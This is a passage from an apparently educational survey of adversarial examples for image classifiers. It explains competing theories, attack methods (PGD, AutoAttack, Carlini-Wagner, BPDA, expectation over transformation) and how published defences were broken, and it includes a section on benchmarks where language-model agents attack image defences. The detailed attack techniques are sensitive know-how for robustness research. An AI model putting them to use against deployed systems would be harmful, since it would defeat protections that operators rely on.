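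After a million steps, the nearer example is still 0.926 from the boundary, so this small network is not fragile. The theorem shows that longer training adds the last bit of robustness very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, since a pair of neurons like this could form inside them, but they have not proved it. The theorems of Vardi and Frei describe where training ends up after unlimited time, so the slow rate also makes them less directly applicable. The feature-averaging proof avoids this problem because it covers a finite number of steps.

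### Useful patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes fragility more to the data, whereas the explanations so far attribute it to the training method. In the paper, a feature is any function that turns a picture into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst mask within the budget. Training for accuracy rewards every useful feature, including non-robust ones that people cannot see. On this view, the input gradient points at real patterns in the data, and a mask works by reversing them.

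To test this, they built a training set in which only the masks linked pictures to the correct classes:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning "cat" into "deer".
3. Add a small mask that makes the classifier output the wrong class. For CIFAR-10, the L2 budget was 0.5.
4. Label the altered picture with that wrong class.
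5. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. The second dataset in the results, Restricted ImageNet, contains larger photographs sorted into a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
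| Masked pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Masked pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test harder to pass, because a network that learned what cats visibly look like would call them "deer" and get them all wrong. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 43.7% is strong evidence that the masks contain information about the real classes.

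In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on perturbed inputs. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

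### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these claims. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelled-data experiment.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tests a simpler explanation, that a mask aimed at "cat" might slightly strengthen ordinary, robust cat features. With random labels, nothing else in the picture counteracts this faint signal, so a network could learn from it. Goh trained a linear model on robust features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when the training labels were random wrong ones, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, when they followed the fixed rule. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result, but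 Goh found no sign of it in the fixed-rule result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some masks contain no useful patterns. The usual attack in these experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while staying within the budget. Nakkiran changed its goal, so that the mask fooled one network while ten others continued to give the correct label. For L-infinity masks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

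| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's masks |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network under attack | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on true labels after training on relabelled pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the fixed wrong labels after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's masks learned to call the visible objects by the wrong names, as a person would. So some of a network's weaknesses come from the network itself, and others come from patterns in the data. Ordinary attacks tend to find the ones that come from the data.

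Nakkiran also built a problem with no subtle patterns to exploit. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1 and a 10% chance of a wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstood L-infinity masks of up to 0.9. A deep network that fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test picture with masks of 0.01. Fitting a wrongly labelled white picture among correctly labelled ones requires a score that changes very steeply. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

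In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted these results. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claim that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough while useful but non-robust features remain.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later tested these features in training methods that don't use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust features carried over well, but non-robust ones were of little use. Non-robust features may therefore be shortcuts specific to training with labels. This doesn't contradict the relabelled-data result, which concerned classifiers trained with labels, but it is evidence against treating the patterns as general facts about what is in a picture.

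### Superposition: more features than dimensions

Another explanation is based on how networks store features. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in a hidden layer. A layer with 500 values has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store more than 500 by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature slightly activates others.

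Ordinary pictures activate few features at a time, so interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the target feature, raising each by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the target. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

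Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to fool and whether training networks to resist attacks reduces superposition. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 hidden values. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to fool, though vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a layer into separate features, reconstructed the layers of robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they cannot show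 that without a way to change it directly in a real model.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes the narrower claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not required for it. In its artificial task, each input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so the correct answer after an attack is always known. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the masks closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than the lack of adversarial examples without compression. Both layers were linear, so the best direction for a given pair of classes is the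 same everywhere and a gradient attack should find it.

They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how a mask would affect classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded against the networks with wider layers, so something other than these overlaps must account for much of their vulnerability.

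*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the set of pictures that a network perceives as members of a class with the corresponding set for people. The network's set has far more dimensions, even when the network is highly robust, so any picture is close to a member of any other class. This is consistent with ordinary training, which never penalises a network for calling meaningless static a "cat". The paper leaves open why gradient descent produces such sets.

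### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these mechanisms can operate in the same network, and the evidence rules out any one factor as the sole cause. Training on the rebuilt pictures of Ilyas and colleagues made a network more robust without any change to the training method, and Min and Vidal's activation function did so without any change to the data. Neither the training method nor the data can therefore explain these gradients alone.

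Researchers disagree about where the brittleness lies. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to certain patterns in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust or brittle depending on how the network stores it. Feature averaging supports the second view, because each cluster centre is a pattern that a better network could use robustly.

The relabelled-data experiment does not settle this. Suppose we repeat it with the 100 clusters. We move each picture by 0.11 in the direction that fools the averaged network, label it with the opposite class, and train a linear classifier from zero weights. Along the direction that separates the true classes, each original picture contributes 1 towards its true class and the mask contributes 1.1 towards the new label. That direction therefore fits all the wrong labels, and by symmetry gradient descent moves the weights along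 it. Clean pictures have no masks, so the classifier labels them all correctly. The surprising 2019 result can therefore appear even when a far more robust classifier could use the same patterns. Gorton and Lewis similarly interpret the masks in the original experiment as carrying interfering combinations of useful features.

Superposition and feature averaging also make different predictions about network width. If networks are fragile because they have too few dimensions for their features, wider layers should help. According to the theorems on clustered data, width makes no difference, because training merges the features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. An experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests how both could be right. They trained networks without a narrow layer but with an increasing penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions the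 networks used fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Extra neurons may not reduce interference if training leaves most of the new dimensions unused.

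## Repeating the step and checking that the gradient can be trusted

A one-step attack relies on the gradient at the original picture, so it can fail if the slope changes along the way. Suppose a picture has two pixels, and an attacker changes the first by u and the second by v, each by at most 0.1. Let the margin (the highest wrong logit minus the correct one) be

margin = −0.2 + u + 0.5v − 20uv

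The model mislabels the picture when the margin is above zero. At the original picture the slopes are 1 for u and 0.5 for v, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The last term subtracts 0.2 and the margin falls to −0.25, which leaves the model further from an error. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 gives a margin of 0.05 and flips the label. FGSM moves the second pixel the wrong way because the slope for v is 0.5 − 20u, which turns negative once u passes 0.025.

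### Projected gradient descent

PGD avoids this by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Earlier researchers had already repeated the FGSM step, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. Under an L-infinity budget ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
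2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel by a small step in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε away, and any value outside the valid range returns to the nearest valid one.
5. Repeat from the second step, and keep the most damaging picture found.

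Under an L2 budget, the step follows the rescaled gradient, and the projection shrinks any mask longer than ε back to length ε. In the two-pixel example, starting from the unaltered picture with steps of 0.04 gives:

| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to first pixel | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Change to second pixel | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
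| Margin | −0.200 | −0.172 | −0.120 | −0.040 | 0.020 | 0.050 |

The second pixel starts in the wrong direction and reverses after one step. The projection first takes effect at step 3, where the first pixel would otherwise have reached 0.12.

The attack can fail if the steps are too large or too small. With steps of 0.1, the example keeps jumping between (0, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). A tester can spot this because the loss goes up and down instead of climbing. With steps of 0.001, twenty steps cannot move any pixel by more than 0.02, so the masks end up well inside the budget. A random start may be at the wrong edge of the permitted range, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least twice the budget, enough to cross the whole range.

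To check whether an attack uses enough steps, a tester can plot the model's accuracy against the number of steps. If accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the attack needs more steps. A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, since the attack may have settled on a poor solution.

Restarting from several random points makes the attack less likely to get stuck. With very small steps, about 38% of random starting points in the example lead to (−0.1, 0.1). The margin there is only −0.05, but both slopes point out of the permitted region, so the attack can't move any further. Five independent starts would all end there less than 1% of the time. The model counts as fooled on a picture if any run succeeds. If extra restarts keep fooling it on more pictures, the tester has not used enough restarts.

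The loss function needs a check too. A poor choice shows up as a large difference in accuracy between attacks that use different losses.

### How strong PGD turned out to be

Mądry and colleagues used PGD both to train networks and to test them. Their MNIST network got 98.8% of clean digits right. With a budget of 0.3, its accuracy depended on how hard they attacked:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
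|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Each step was 0.01, so 40 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.4, less than the 0.6 width of the permitted range. This may be one reason that longer runs helped. For their CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 grey levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

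Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended at very different masks, nearly at right angles to each other, but the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This was nearly right for their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later attacked those networks with stronger methods and measured accuracies of 88.5% on MNIST and 44.0% on CIFAR-10. For many other defences, PGD with ordinary settings greatly overestimated the accuracy.

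### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed PGD's failures on two of its usual settings, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget to explore the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best picture found so far. The tester chooses only the total number of steps.

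They also introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which is the margin divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Across 43 models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best version of ordinary PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%. The loss made a much larger difference for some models. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% with a targeted version of DLR.

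AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, FAB, which searches for the smallest mask that fools the model, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. It counts the model as fooled on a picture if any of the four succeeds. Different attacks succeed on different pictures, so combining them can lower accuracy further. On one defence, accuracy was 20.44% under the best single attack and 18.50% under the four together.

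Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that do not use randomness. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). But recent evaluators also want adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs after the defence is final, knowing exactly how it works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the main advice of a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others: adapt the attack to the defence, use several kinds of attack, and verify that each has converged. Even a defence's own adaptive tests may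 be too weak. *AutoDojo* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports that Tramèr and others in 2020 broke thirteen image defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks.

### Searching for the smallest mask

PGD and Auto-PGD work within a fixed budget, while other attacks search for the smallest mask that changes the label. If a tester knew the smallest mask for every picture, the model's accuracy at any budget would be the share of pictures that it classifies correctly and whose smallest mask exceeds that budget. One search would then give the accuracy at every budget. In practice, the searches find small masks that may not be the smallest, so a model can be less robust than the results suggest.

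*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the model as linear, takes the shortest step to the boundary, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. For a linear model with two classes, the first step is exact. The four-pixel model has a score of 0.5 and weights (2, −1, 3, −2), whose squares add up to 18. The shortest mask is −0.5/18 times the weights, or about (−0.056, 0.028, −0.083, 0.056), with an L2 length of 0.118. This brings the score to zero, which is on the boundary, so DeepFool lengthens the final mask by 2% to cross it.

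With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then moves the picture toward the nearest class. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its masks averaged 3.0% of the picture's L2 length. The masks from Szegedy's L-BFGS method averaged 3.9% and took over 7 seconds each, compared with 0.22 for DeepFool's. FGSM's averaged 13%, but the comparison is unfair to FGSM because its sign mask suits an L-infinity limit, and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same FGSM mask size for every picture, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

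Carlini and Wagner built a slower and more thorough search for a chosen target label. It minimises

size of the mask + c × (how far the target's logit is behind the highest other logit)

The second term drops to zero once the target class has the highest score, and from then on the search only shrinks the mask. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and it always succeeded when c was above 1 but found larger masks. The attack therefore searches for a good c separately for each picture, taking up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value it tries.

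This balance also explains why cross-entropy does badly in such a search. Its gradient averaged about one millionth at the original picture but about 0.5 at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end, so the mask's size then has almost no effect on the search.

Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel of the altered picture as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w. Clipping inside the loss can trap a search, because the loss has zero slope with respect to a pixel pushed past the limit, so the gradient doesn't show how to bring it back. If rounding to whole grey levels made the attack fail, they changed pixel values one at a time until it worked again.

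A search for the smallest mask ends at the boundary, where a slight variation in the model can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein left FAB, a search of this kind, out of their tests of randomised defences for this reason. An attack with a fixed budget can push well past the boundary.

### When a failed attack means nothing

Even a well-tuned attack may fail because the gradient is uninformative. In this situation, called gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but following the model's gradient does not lead to them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes ways to measure how much gradient masking a network has.

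Saturated outputs are one cause. In defensive distillation, very large logits made the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, shrank the logits before the softmax, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and made the model output the label they chose on 96.4% of images.

Processing steps with no useful derivative also mask the gradient. Suppose the four-pixel model first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, which makes the input gradient zero. The standard response is to keep the rounding in the forward pass but compute the backward pass as if rounding left the pixels unchanged. The gradient is then the same as before, and the sign mask with a budget of 0.1 gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Rounding doesn't change these values, so the label flips as it did without the defence.

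Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The stand-in can be any smooth function close to the real one. When a step denoises or compresses a picture, its output looks much like its input, so a stand-in that returns its input unchanged is often close enough. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that the forward pass must still use the real function, because against some defences, using the stand-in in both directions was much less effective or failed entirely.

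Randomness in a defence can also make the gradient misleading. If the defence resizes each picture by a random amount, one backward pass gives the gradient for only one resizing, and a mask that works for it may fail for the next. The attacker needs a mask that raises the average loss, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. So at each step the attack runs the model several times with fresh randomness and averages the gradients. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose the noise in one entry of the gradient is normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times the entry's true value. A single pass then gets the sign right only 63% of the time. Averaging 100 passes cuts the noise tenfold and gets the sign right more than 99.9% of the time.

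Very deep loops are the remaining common cause of unreliable gradients. Some defences "purify" a picture by repeatedly adjusting it before classification. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at each pass, so over 100 passes a factor of 0.5 shrinks it by about 10³⁰ times, and a factor of 1.5 enlarges it by about 4 × 10¹⁷ times. Attackers can replace the loop with a stand-in on the backward pass, or avoid differentiating through it by searching only among pictures that it leaves unchanged.

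Storing the whole loop for backpropagation also takes a lot of memory, so evaluators are tempted to approximate the gradient. DiffPure, a defence that purifies pictures with a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators), first withstood an attack that used an approximate gradient. Other researchers later judged that attack flawed, and *ADBM* (2024) found that even their improved attacks were insufficient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes the exact gradient of the entire process and averages over the randomness. It saves memory by recomputing intermediate values as needed.

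A model can mask its gradient without any of these obvious obstacles. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in fully differentiable networks, so reading the code for suspicious steps is not enough to rule masking out.

### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested how common masking was among the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the nine that argued for robustness against white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, under the conditions each paper had set for itself. Four of the seven show the pattern:

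| Defence | Main obstacle for the gradient | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Step with no useful derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the picture from clean patches and similar changes, ImageNet | No useful derivative, plus randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
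| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Very deep loop | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers hoped to stop the network from behaving like a linear model, but the encoding mostly made the gradient useless. They also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, lower than the accuracy of adversarial training on its own.

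The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack covering many random patterns as "computationally impossible", but averaging over samples made it practical. Another defence, which randomly switches off neurons, had been tested only against one-step attacks. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero.

One defence, Defense-GAN, partly survived. It replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce, and the attack succeeded on 45% of digits. The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below the claimed figure.

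### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed results that suggest masking. Each should be impossible, or nearly so, if the gradient attack is working properly.

- **One step beats many.** A many-step attack can reach every mask that one step can. If FGSM fools more pictures than PGD, then PGD is probably stuck or badly tuned.
- **Attacks without gradients beat gradient attacks.** Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can. On one defence in Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack left 20.44% accuracy and the best gradient attack left 32.34%. Random sampling should also not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
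- **An unlimited budget does not reach full success.** With no limit, the attacker can swap the picture for one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every picture the same grey.
- **A larger budget does not help.** It permits every mask that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise with the budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports that for one network trained on ballot images, Auto-PGD's success went up and down as the budget grew.
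- **Masks from another model work better than the model's own.** The model's own gradient should be the best guide to its weaknesses. Masks made on a different network cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer model to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack left 80%. The evidence of masking was in their own results.

Many researchers came to assume that a model with none of these signs is free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had also acknowledged. One sign is enough to make a robustness claim doubtful, but a model that shows none may still be masking its gradient.

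The same goes for adding steps and restarts. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that doing so barely lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and concludes that masking is not a problem. That check can rule out an attack that stopped too early, but not a gradient of exactly zero, because extra steps of size zero leave the input unchanged. The paper's AutoAttack results are better evidence because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradient.

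Comparing the true gradient with several stand-ins gives a more direct check. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. The accuracy of one defence collapsed under adaptive attacks, as a masked model's would. Another, which rebuilds pictures with realistic detail, kept most of its accuracy, and the true gradient was the best or nearly the best guide for attacking it. At a budget of 16/255, though, one stand-in sometimes beat the true gradient, which suggests some masking at large budgets.

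A tester can also check the attack on a model known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann and others proposed replacing the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every picture has an adversarial example nearby. If the attack fails to find an adversarial example for even one picture, it is too weak to show that the original model is robust.

### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, feeds them to one network, and takes predictions from many of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines the predictions while limiting the influence of any single layer or class score. The defence did well against AutoAttack without adversarial training. The masks computed against it also looked like their target class, which many people take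 as a sign of real robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first ran two checks. A plot of the loss around a picture was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when they switched off the randomness. The original attack also passed only 60% of the tests on a model built to be vulnerable. They then improved the attack one change at a time, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

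| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Masks made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a margin loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with an adapted Auto-PGD gave final figures of 10.9% and 13.6%. These come from only 100 test pictures, but the margin of error is a few points, much smaller than the drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10. The largest single improvement came from making the masks on a copy of the model that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then applying them to the defended model. Masks made with the defended model's own gradient worked less well, which is one of the classic warning signs that a gradient can't be trusted. None of the techniques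 was new. Zhang and colleagues conclude that running AutoAttack unchanged is not a sufficient test.

Attacks can have bugs too. In the first version of this evaluation, the code ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture. The masks could therefore grow to ten times the permitted size, which made the defence look even weaker than it is. Fort found the error. The corrected attack saves its pictures to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence and data.

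### Can AI agents find these faults?

Most of this work consists of applying known methods carefully, so AI agents might be able to do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving language models the code of 75 image defences and asking for images that fool the defences. Of the 75 defences, 51 came from research repositories and 24 were tidy versions written for a course on evaluating robustness. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the models' images is less than half its accuracy on clean images.

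The agent works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try one FGSM step, and extend that to many steps. In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage on 31 of the 51 research defences, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the fourth on 11. Messy code stopped it from running the other 20, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

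One agent got past a step with no derivative by writing its own gradient, which just returned the sum of the pixels. The code ran, but this gave no useful direction. When a masked gradient made repeated steps fail even though a single step worked, the agents never found the correct repair.

Newer models did better within months. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the research ones, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. These models date from the first half of 2025, so the results probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

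*Claudini* (2026), which used an agent to develop attacks on language models, argues that a new defence should at least survive attacks that an agent has designed and tuned for it. But an agent that cannot repair a masked gradient will mistake a masked model for a robust one, so an agent's failed attacks need the same checks as a person's.

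## Reading the mask as a picture

The input gradient has one entry for each pixel value, so it can be displayed as a picture. Testers display it to see what an attack changes. Researchers trying to explain a model's decisions display it to see which parts of the input image mattered, and they call the result a saliency map.

### One array, two uses

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, describe the basic recipe for a saliency map. It takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit and ranks the pixels by the size of their entries, ignoring the signs. An FGSM attack does the opposite, keeping the signs and ignoring the sizes. In the four-pixel model, whose score has the gradient (2, −1, 3, −2), the two uses give:

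| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (size of the entry) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sign mask, budget 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Contribution to the score (weight × pixel) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Pixel 3 is three times as bright as pixel 2 in the saliency map, but the mask changes both by the same amount. The last row shows how much each pixel's present value adds to the score. Pixel 1 adds the most, although pixel 3 has the larger gradient. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a change in a pixel, which can differ from what the pixel adds now.

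To display gradients as pictures, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest to the range from 0 to 1. After rescaling, a model with tiny gradients and one with huge gradients can produce equally bright pictures, so brightness doesn't indicate how easy a model is to fool.

The picture also depends on which output the tester differentiates. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of an ordinary classifier can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. For example, suppose 50 times the brightness of the top-left pixel is added to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities stay the same, but the top-left pixel now dominates a saliency map made from one logit. The gradients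 of the loss and the margin do not change, so attacks that follow them work as before. A tester who wants to see what an attack would use should therefore display the gradient of the loss or the margin.

### Static and outlines

For ordinary networks, the picture usually looks like static. The same thing happens in the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s, so depth is not the only cause. They noted that a person would not readily connect even its optimal sign mask with the difference between a 3 and a 7. The mask also looks more cluttered because it ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries.

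Tsipras and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. In the adversarially trained networks, the loss gradient followed edges and other features that people notice, without any smoothing. They also ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training, such as an L2 budget of 40 instead of 1 on the ImageNet pictures. The resulting pictures often looked like members of another class when the attacked network was robust, but like noisy copies of the original when it was an ordinary one.

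Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. Methods other than adversarial training can also produce them. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the picture.

The evidence for the label "human-aligned" is mostly visual, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out. A numerical comparison supports it less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the pictures a network assigns to a class. The overlap was about what chance would give for ordinary networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

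Readable gradients have practical effects. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to build explanations that show how a picture would have to change to get a different label. Readable gradients may also be a privacy risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct private training data from a model. It reports that more robust models leak more, and that the gradients these attacks follow generally have more recognisable structure in those models.

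### How much structure the static has

A gradient that looks like static can still be quite predictable. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compared the gradients at successive steps of attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their cosine similarity was typically about 0.9, or an angle of 26 degrees. Two unrelated directions would have a similarity of around 0.002 in the network they mainly studied, which has 268,203 input values.

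Two gradients of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9 differ by about 45% of that length. Changes of this size at every step can add up to a large change over the whole path, so a similarity of 0.9 between steps can be consistent with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that the gradient changes by more than 250% on the way to an FGSM example.

Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradient into square tiles, replaced every entry with its tile's average, and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the original. They report that the similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles. If the entries were independent, with an average of zero, it would be about 1/k for tiles k pixels wide, or 0.1 for tiles 10 pixels wide. An attacker who has to estimate the gradient can use both kinds of structure to make fewer queries.

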